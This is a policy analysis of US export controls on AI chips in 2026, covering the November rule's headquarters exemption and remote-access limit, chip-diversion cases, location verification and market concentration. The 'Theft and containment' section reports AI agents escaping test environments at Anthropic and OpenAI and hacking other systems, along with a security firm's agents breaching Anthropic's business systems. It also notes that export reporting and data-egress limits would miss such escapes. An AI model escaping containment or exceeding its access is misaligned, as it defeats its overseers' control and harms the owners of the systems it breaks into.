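The November rule restores the licence requirements that applied before 2025 to countries BIS considers risky, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because, according to BIS, they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

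Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, do not need the new licence in the five countries if certain reporting requirements are met. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting, according to Morrison Foerster. Gayed says the reports are monthly and began on 1 December 2026.

Suppose an American company and a Malaysian company own neighbouring data centres in Malaysia, and each wants 5,000 chips. They use the same guards, locks and software, and rent to similar customers. The American company can take delivery once its supplier has arranged to report the sale, but the Malaysian company needs a licence, which BIS may refuse. If the Malaysian company sold itself to an American parent, it would qualify for the exemption without changing anything at the site.

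In its summary of the rule, BIS cites the risk of diversion as the reason for the licences but gives no separate reason for the exemption. Its other statements suggest that the reason is economic and strategic advantage. The press release says that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology, and in the Diffusion Rule BIS had argued that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. Neither statement implies that American operators guard their chips better than others do.

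A better argument for the exemption is that an American parent is easier to punish. Its executives, bank accounts and most valuable contracts are within reach of American courts, so its expected penalty is higher than that of a foreign company whose own government may protect it. This raises F in the deterrence condition. That is a reasonable ground for some difference in treatment, but being easier to punish doesn't show who rents the chips or whether a local manager is selling them. A supplier's monthly report can record what the supplier shipped and to whom, but is much less likely to reveal who is using the chips a year later.

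The exemption also encourages infiltration, because someone who wants chips for a forbidden buyer no longer has to pass a review of customers and security plans and only has to appear to be American. How hard it is to appear American depends on how BIS determines where a company is headquartered and how closely it examines ownership.

In two years the basis for trust has moved far from vetting. BIS would have vetted every operator under Data Center VEU, and under the Diffusion Rule it would have vetted even companies from allied countries before giving them universal status. In the five countries, the current exemption requires an American headquarters but no vetting. British and Japanese operators, which the Diffusion Rule placed in the favoured group, now need licences for sites in Singapore, while their American competitors do not.

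The exemption's terms treat large and small American firms alike. An American start-up with 500 chips in Thailand qualifies as easily as the biggest cloud company, and avoids the cost of FedRAMP High assessments and host-government negotiations. Small firms in the five countries and large foreign firms are worse off. On paper, the 2025 tiers raised the cost of qualifying, and the 2026 exemption removes that cost for American firms only.

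BIS can still approve chip designers by name. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, which is easier if BIS has approved the designer. The November rule makes approval more valuable to unapproved designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, because it leaves them fewer alternatives.

### The limit on remote customers

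The November rule works differently for remote customers, because it applies to every data centre. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, other embargoed countries or Macau. BIS called this a logical extension of existing controls, since a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a licence to buy the same chips. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see.

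"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H200s or 2,500 chips rated at the 4,800 TPP threshold. Newer chips have higher ratings, so the number of chips needed to pass that total will keep falling.

The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. At an assumed 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule used to define the most advanced models. BIS also wanted to cover running such models, and a few hundred chips can serve many users. Chinese companies may still get licences, because BIS reviews these applications case by case. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already moved applications to ship chips such as the H200 to China itself from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

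Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The control also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for European clients needs a licence if it later rents too many to a Chinese client. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American operators in the five countries are exempt from the new country licences, but nothing in BIS's summary exempts them from this control.

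The new limit on remote customers applies whether or not officials trust the operator. In 2024 BIS would have imposed such a limit only on operators that volunteered for vetting. The new approach is closer to the modest check for everyone that Martonosi and Barnett's work on airport screening would support.

BIS has dropped the customer reports and on-site reviews that were part of Data Center VEU, which would have helped show whether operators comply. The new control relies mainly on companies investigating their own customers and on what an exporter knows when it ships.

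Customers can also split their demand. As Morrison Foerster reads the rule, BIS adds up computing power across sites only if they are "linked", meaning they share work and data as a single system. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at all of them. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could use the 7,000 chips to run existing models or many smaller experiments. Officials would have to compare customer lists from different operators to notice this.

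## Diversion and security failures among established AI firms

Trusted status for AI data centres assumes that chips are safer with a well-known company than with an obscure one. BIS never put its data-centre tiers into operation, so there are no approved operators whose conduct anyone could check. Nvidia's preferred customers and the big server makers, which have reputations to protect, offer some evidence. Some of these firms, or people who worked for them, have since come under investigation.

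### Megaspeed of Singapore

Megaspeed rents out AI computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation in 2023, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in the region. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces the company back to 2015, when it was called 7Road International, so Bloomberg was probably counting from its change of name in March 2023. Either way, the company had almost no record in AI when Nvidia approved it.

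A careful reader of its filings would have had several questions. Assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, yet the cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investment in 2024. This may have an innocent explanation, such as equipment bought on credit. Its parent company, Swiftdata, was formed only in October 2023, and the two firms list the same two officers.

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records obtained by Reuters, with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so the real trade was smaller. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences.

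The largest orders for servers with Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips total 6,516 machines. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 52,000 chips, slightly more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary licences would have allowed for all unapproved buyers in a middle-tier country combined through 2027.

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, is the customer that appears most often. Apex agreed to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems built on Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips, and $1.52 billion for 440 more, or about $3.45 million per system. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered Blackwell systems for about $3.8 million each, including extra components. If the systems are comparable, Apex was putting down about 90% of the hardware's price, which makes it look more like a buyer than a tenant.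 But a young cloud company might also lawfully finance its equipment through customer deposits like these.

Investigators are looking into whether chips were sent to China. Chinese firms may also have remotely used chips that stayed outside China, and for years BIS did not treat renting computing power over a network as an export. The evidence for physical diversion is still indirect. Bloomberg reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive, but this doesn't show that the chips came through Megaspeed. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported the hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

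The Megaspeed case began with the Commerce Department, not with Nvidia's vetting. According to the official timeline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the department spotted possible diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister later said his country had investigated Huang and found no basis for prosecution. Singapore's inquiry into the company continues.

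Nvidia's list may not have kept its hardware away from Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after the ban, Speedmatrix ordered Blackwell systems at $3.8 million each from Aivres. Aivres is a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the American blacklist.

BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other firms on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted anything. The company says it obeys all relevant laws and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

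Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS acted. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) allege, citing press reports, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held up the listing while his family's investment firm owned Nvidia shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also blamed Lutnick's department. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Nvidia contacted Commerce employees about the inquiry in August 2025, after an under secretary told the company it could. BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book", and the Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. A more ordinary reason for the delay is that the Justice Department had taken over the criminal investigation, and Commerce may not have wanted to interfere.

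Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, and returned less than two weeks later. China denies that she is a spy. Nobody has shown that the relationship affected Nvidia's approval of Megaspeed. Even without such a relationship, a supplier that earns money on every sale has little reason to scrutinise a fast-growing customer.

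### The Supermicro prosecution

Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, has been in business since 1993, far longer than Megaspeed. On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested one of its founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. Prosecutors charged Liaw, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun and the general manager of Supermicro's Taiwan office with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese buyers through a company in South-East Asia (Fortune, 2026).

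The indictment alleges that the defendants used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The Taiwan manager was still at large in March.

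Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself. A review of past compliance would have found the company's earlier export-control violation, but officials would probably not have refused trusted status to a major American manufacturer on that basis alone.

The case also illustrates the best argument for trusting established firms, that they have more to lose. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro's shares fell about 12 percent in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests, although the company had not been charged. A shell company has no share price, so it does not face this kind of loss. The risk deters individual employees less, because they may gain more from an illegal sale than they expect to lose if the company suffers. The cocaine on the MSC Gayane raised the same problem.

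### Diversion through small and shell companies

Small firms divert chips too. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a little-known Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A month earlier, prosecutors had charged four people with sending 400 older Nvidia chips to China with the help of a Florida company that called itself a property business but had allegedly never sold any property. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore has charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

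| Case | Standing beforehand | Amount at issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia | $13.3 billion in overlapping deals, not all completed | Blacklisted as a risk; denies wrongdoing |
| Supermicro employees and contractor | Senior staff of a large American server maker | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea; co-founder denies the charges |
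| Hao Global | Little-known Texas company | At least $160 million of chips | Guilty pleas |
| Florida property business | Alleged front company | 400 older chips | Charges brought in November 2025 |

The larger diversion cases involve better-known firms, but that doesn't mean established firms are more likely to divert chips. Suppliers will sell far more to a major customer than to an unknown one, so each dishonest deal through a major customer can be larger. Comparing established firms fairly with others requires the share of each group's chips that is diverted, which nobody has published.

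In a hypothetical example, established firms buy a million chips and divert 1 percent of them, while shell companies buy 20,000 and divert 25 percent. Established firms then account for 10,000 of the 15,000 diverted chips, but a chip sold to a shell company is 25 times as likely to be diverted. In that case, officials should check shell companies first but keep checking other buyers too.

The categories also overlap. Megaspeed had Nvidia's approval and billions of dollars of orders, but also some features of a shell company. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that The Straits Times found no sign of activity when it visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025. Prosecutors allege that insiders at Supermicro, a well-known company, worked through an obscure intermediary. A doubtful buyer can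 therefore get chips through an approved seller.

### What vetting the buyers would have caught

The Data Center VEU application requires a customer list and information about ownership, so it would probably have exposed much of what now looks odd about Megaspeed. Officials would have seen a company with no revenue in 2023 whose main customer belonged to Alibaba. They would have had to decide whether to approve it, and they might still have done so, since serving a Chinese customer from abroad was not in itself forbidden.

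An applicant could have left Apex off the list. The committee's intelligence agencies might have noticed, as might anyone who compared the list with the company's bank records. But if Megaspeed had filled in the form honestly and changed its customers a year later, officials would have depended on its half-yearly reports to learn of the change.

Vetting Supermicro would have achieved much less, because the alleged offenders were employees and a contractor. Officials would have needed to examine the intermediary that received the servers. VEU status would have required the intermediary to accept on-site reviews, but dummy servers, which were allegedly used in this case, can fool an inspector who only counts servers.

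Ownership checks also need clear rules. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia bought advanced chips without licences after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved an older licence requirement elsewhere in the regulations, and some suppliers seem to have assumed that the requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and said this had applied since November 2023. A subsidiary could have disclosed its Chinese parent and still received the chips.

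The government's own vetting has also drawn criticism. Since December 2025 the United States has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved buyers in China. In a letter on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) website, the committee's senior minority member and a House counterpart allege that Commerce approved "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. The letter cites press reports and opens an investigation, so the claims are untested. If they are right, officials missed something that a visit or even a phone call might have revealed. According to an EconoTimes headline, the United States has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, many times the number in Megaspeed's server orders.

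PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) reports that Huang now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, though he maintains that Nvidia has complied with export controls. Because a company can obey the law and still misjudge its customers, officials have reason not to treat a supplier's approval as a substitute for their own.

### Theft and containment at the leading laboratories

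A data centre that keeps its chips away from prohibited buyers can still have a model stolen or fail to control it. Two incidents in October 2026 are relevant to the risk of theft.

Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

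On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

The VEU criteria would probably have caught neither incident, because they apply to foreign data centres that want controlled chips, and these incidents involved office systems and a meeting room. The 2025 security baseline would have made an operator isolate the weights of its most advanced models and screen its staff, but mainly for ties to embargoed countries. A company could meet the whole baseline at its data centre in Malaysia and still have a poorly secured payroll system in its home country.

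The incidents are also poor evidence of how well either company guards its weights. The intruders did not reach the weights, but there is no public sign that they tried. Messages and employee records from office systems can still help a thief choose whom to bribe or impersonate.

Containment failures are even less closely related to export control. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg (December 2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this testing outside European law.

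If such an escape had happened at a validated data centre, the operator's next half-yearly report would still have listed the right number of chips in the right building and no forbidden customers. It could truthfully have described the chips' use as testing the operator's own models. The operator might have had to report a security incident if one of its required controls had failed, but no control covered whether a model could break out of a test. The limits on outgoing data might have helped by accident, but they covered connections with access to the weights, and an agent usually runs its commands on a separate machine. Commands that break into another computer also use very little bandwidth.

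Export-control tiers therefore don't cover how a laboratory builds or contains its models. Officials could add requirements on this, though export-control staff are not an obvious choice to judge whether laboratories meet them.

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most established AI companies, so size and reputation did not prevent the escapes. This doesn't show that small laboratories are safer. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their escapes, while a smaller company might not notice one or might keep quiet about it. As with CTPAT members' recorded incidents, a low count can reflect good conduct or little monitoring. But the leading companies have the most capable models, which are presumably better at escaping, so a tier that gave these companies lighter checks because of their standing would reduce scrutiny where an escape could do the most harm.

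### Checking the chips as well as the companies

Officials have less need to trust a chip's owner if they can check the chip's location. The usual proposal is location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 38 milliseconds.

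When a location check times a chip's reply, a slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but the chip can look nearer only if someone has copied its key or found a way to answer on its behalf. Officials can therefore clear a chip that replies quickly, but a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

This would have been most useful against the scheme that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server can't sign a message. It would also treat every buyer alike, whether a well-known manufacturer or a new company. A small cloud company would not need a long record or a compliance department to pass, though its chips would need to be reachable over a network.

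Device location checks would not detect remote customers. If Megaspeed's servers stayed in Malaysia while Alibaba used them from China, every chip would pass. Officials would still need customer records, which the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to make data centres examine. Device checks could therefore replace some vetting of owners but hardly any vetting of customers.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. The version introduced in the Senate in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location-verification mechanism in controlled chips before export, and required exporters to report chips they learned had been diverted. On 24 November 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reported that the bill was on course to be included in the year-end defence legislation with other export-control bills, and that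 AI developers including OpenAI supported these bills. Congress had not yet passed the Act, and the final text may differ.

Nvidia has mainly objected to hidden controls, arguing in August 2025 that back doors or remote off-switches in chips would give hackers a way in. Location checks don't require either, since a chip can sign a message without letting anyone disable it. But foreign buyers may not believe that. A few days before Nvidia made its argument, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in one of its chips, after American politicians called for tracking features. Customers who distrust such features might switch to Chinese chips, and American officials would then know less about where the world's AI computing power is.

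Nvidia has developed optional location software, but a smuggler won't install it, so a useful version would have to be hard to remove. Chips already in use might need an update from owners who don't want to cooperate. Some legitimate data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security, so officials couldn't tell remotely whether an unresponsive chip was in a secure laboratory or on its way to a forbidden buyer. Officials would have to visit the site or let the operator run a verification server there that officials trust.

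False alarms could overwhelm a small agency. If a million chips responded once a month and one in a thousand failed because of a network fault, officials would have to sort through 1,000 harmless alerts every month. Checking again the next day would remove most of them. Clustered alerts would deserve more attention than single ones, since smugglers tend to move whole servers.

Officials also have to act on the alerts. By June 2025 Commerce had asked for Megaspeed's sales records, Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents had been inside its premises, yet officials did not blacklist it until November 2026. A location alert would have given them stronger evidence, but the same officials would still have had to make the decision.

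## Who would gain: evidence on cost, lobbying and market share

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Trusted status for data centres can't explain this rise of a little over one percentage point a quarter, because BIS appears never to have approved an operator and never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. To show that a future trusted tier had entrenched the five companies, a study would have to find that their share was growing faster than that.

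### How AI computing power is divided

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and converts other chips by their peak speed. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Google owned roughly 5 million of these, almost 4 million of them in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

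That leaves about 24 percent for everyone else. The most important group is probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the largest, and Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among dozens of others. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of that equipment. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the 24 percent, so the share that small firms own is unknown.

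The share of the world's AI computing power held by everyone outside the big five, Chinese companies included, fell from 37 to 29 percent. But the total stock tripled in 2025 alone, so their holdings more than doubled.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Google's 25 percent contributes 625 points. Meta has roughly 10 percent, which leaves 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If none of those three is bigger than Google, the total for the five companies is between about 1,150 and 1,500, depending on how the three divide their share. American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The total is only a rough guide, because Google and Meta keep much of their computing power for themselves, so the market for renting chips could be more concentrated than chip ownership.

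The leading AI laboratories are a separate group because some of them own almost no chips. The table gives estimates of the computing power each laboratory used in December 2025, taken from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Laboratory | Thousands of H100s | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
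| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551 to 700 | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100s, or 31 percent of all the computing power sold. Their share of the chips in operation was higher, because new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months, which would make their share 38 percent. If installation took six months, about 12 million would be running and their share would be just over half.

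OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. They probably used 15 to 20 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 percent and grew a third faster than the rest of the world, they would use about 80 percent within five years. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects them to control most of the available computing power by 2028, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

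Both forecasts assume that revenue and investment keep pace, as they have so far. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The laboratories' share is therefore rising for commercial reasons that have little to do with export rules.

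### Who supported and who opposed the tiers

Most of the large companies that spoke publicly about the Diffusion Rule attacked it, whereas we would expect them to have supported it if they had designed it to protect themselves.

Oracle was among the rule's fiercest critics. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, wrote in January 2025 that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent and hand it to Chinese companies. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier, and the rule would have limited how much of its computing power it could put there. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Nvidia earns more when it has many buyers. A system that steered sales towards a few giant cloud companies would have weakened its bargaining position, particularly as two of its biggest customers, Google and Amazon, also design their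 own chips.

Microsoft's position was closer to what the capture story predicts. When BIS published the rule, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could meet the rule's security standards. In February 2025 he asked the Trump administration to drop the limits on chip numbers in middle-tier countries but keep the security requirements. That would have suited Microsoft well, because the limits restricted large companies, while small ones would have struggled to afford the security requirements. Smith's public argument was that the limits would push countries such as Poland and India towards Chinese suppliers. The security requirements had a public purpose too, so his position doesn't show that Microsoft was trying to keep rivals out.

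Anthropic supported the rule. In an April 2025 submission, it asked BIS to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips under agreements between governments. It also asked BIS to reduce the limit on purchases without a licence, because it feared that smugglers would spread their orders across shell companies. The smuggling cases described earlier give some support to this concern, but the change would have hurt small buyers most, since the licence-free route was the easiest for them. It would have cost Anthropic very little, because Anthropic rents its chips mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI also wanted to keep the three groups of countries, but with more countries in the top one.

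Smaller cloud companies seem to have taken little part in the public debate, but they may still have had objections. A company with 2,000 chips may not employ anyone who reads export regulations, just as the small importers in the earlier example had too little at stake to pay for a lobbyist.

Allied governments objected mainly to the rule's ranking of countries. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, and on the day the White House announced the rule, two European commissioners said it was in America's interest for the whole Union to buy chips without limits. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also criticised the ranking, saying the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon. It also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to the law firm Jenner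 & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The 2024 Data Center VEU programme drew much less opposition, presumably because it was voluntary and left ordinary licences in place. Companies opposed the tiers once BIS combined them with limits on everyone else.

Opposition from large firms counts against the idea that they wrote the 2025 rule, but it is weaker evidence on whether the rule would have entrenched them. A company can oppose a rule that cuts its own sales by 5 percent even if the rule cuts its smaller rivals' sales by 50 percent.

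### The "trusted United States person"

The GAIN AI Act is a better test, because it offered large American companies a privilege without country limits on their rivals. Senator Jim Banks proposed it in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. It would also have created a "trusted United States person", broadly an American company that met conditions on ownership and security and accepted audits. Such a company could have sent chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence.

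The large cloud companies stood to gain in two ways, since they often wait for Nvidia's newest chips and also build data centres abroad. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon did too. Anthropic also supported it. Nvidia opposed it and said it would restrict competition worldwide. Like Microsoft, Nvidia had a clear interest, because the bill would have put its Chinese customers at the back of the queue.

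The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill it passed in October 2025, but congressional negotiators left the act out of the final version that December, after the White House and Nvidia had lobbied against it. This is the clearest example in the AI debate of large companies supporting a privilege they would probably have qualified for, and they lost to another large company, Nvidia. Claims that "industry" has captured export policy should therefore specify which companies, since chip sellers and buyers often want opposite things.

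American companies got something similar a year later. The November 2026 rule exempts them from the new licences in five countries if the exporter files monthly reports, and it leaves out the security conditions and audits that the GAIN AI Act would have required. There is no public evidence that the cloud companies asked for this. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This makes the exemption's origins harder to trace, since companies normally take their technical arguments to BIS. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and those comments should show more clearly what each company wants.

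### Reactions to the headquarters exemption

Some people in the affected countries expect American cloud companies to benefit. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) cites a source in the Thai technology industry who expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption. Thai and other non-American operators would wait longer for chips and pay more for customer checks, while Chinese cloud companies might switch to Chinese chips. Unnamed analysts in the same article think some corporate customers will move to the American platforms to be surer of getting the newest chips.

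This prediction is reasonable, but it comes largely from one anonymous source, in an article published the day the rule took effect. The prediction also resembles what happened in American trucking, where customers' demands for certified carriers mattered more to many firms than the time they saved at the border. Customers could move to American operators even if BIS approved every Thai licence, because they could not know in advance that it would.

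Investors in Malaysia reacted quickly. Shares in MN Holdings, a company involved in building data centres, fell by as much as 19.35 percent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. One property consultant said investors had become choosier but had not left. A former project manager in Shanghai thought up to half of the capacity operators had signed up for in South-East Asia might never be built.

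None of this isolates the exemption's effect, because the rule also limited remote access by Chinese companies on the same day. Mustaffa's sources worried mostly about projects that depend on Chinese customers. The remote-access limit covers American operators too, so the useful comparison is between American and non-American operators, both without Chinese customers. If the non-American operators' projects stall while the American ones go ahead, the exemption is probably the reason. Nobody has had time to collect that evidence. Two Singaporean ministries have said they are consulting affected companies about the rule's impact on business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

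### The cost of the security standard

The Diffusion Rule's most expensive requirement was probably FedRAMP High, which has 410 security controls. For *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO collected cost estimates from agencies and cloud companies that had sought FedRAMP authorisation at various levels. The estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because the agencies and companies calculated costs differently. High is the strictest level, so its costs should be towards the top of that range.

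Suppose that meeting the standard costs $3 million and a chip costs $30,000. A company could buy 1,700 H200s a year in a middle-tier country without approval, for $51 million. For a company that needed slightly more, the $3 million would add about 6 percent to a year's spending on chips. For an operator buying 50,000 chips, it would add 0.2 percent. As in customs programmes, the burden as a share of spending is much smaller for larger buyers, but the smallest buyers would not have needed approval at all.

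The big cloud companies also had a head start, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already had FedRAMP High authorisation for services they sell to the American government. They would still have needed an assessment for a new site in Warsaw, but they had the staff, the paperwork and a relationship with an assessor.

Recent reform has made FedRAMP quicker, though mainly at the lower levels. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, launched FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence. The agency started with the lowest security level and planned to leave High until last. In July it said its final review, which had taken more than a year, now took about five weeks.

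Under the Diffusion Rule, private assessors did the checking and data centre operators didn't need the government's authorisation, so a shorter government queue would not have helped applicants. Automated evidence could have saved money if BIS had accepted it.

### Licence delays and the value of an exemption

An exemption from licensing is worth more when licences take longer. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and refused about 2 percent of them, according to figures Reuters published in August 2025. By then, thousands of applications had stalled during upheaval at the agency, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years.

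Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100 per hour in 2024. At $2 an hour, 10,000 chips bring in $480,000 a day, so a 38-day wait would cost an operator about $18 million in lost rent and a six-month wait about $86 million. These are upper limits, since an operator can apply while it is still building and doesn't pay for electricity while it waits. Even a small part of $86 million would exceed the $3 million for a security assessment, so the wait probably matters more than the cost of certification to any operator that can afford to build at this scale.

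Waiting costs about the same per chip for a large operator as for a small one, so a queue doesn't favour size the way a fixed certification fee does. It favours companies that are allowed to skip it, which in the five countries are American companies of any size. But a large company can serve its customers from another country while it waits, whereas a new one with a single site and a loan secured on its chips may run out of money.

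Large companies can also negotiate for licences. Smith announced in November 2025 that Microsoft had obtained licences for advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates, while many other exporters were still waiting. An operator that gets its licences this way has less need for formal trusted status.

### What happened to web vendors under European privacy law

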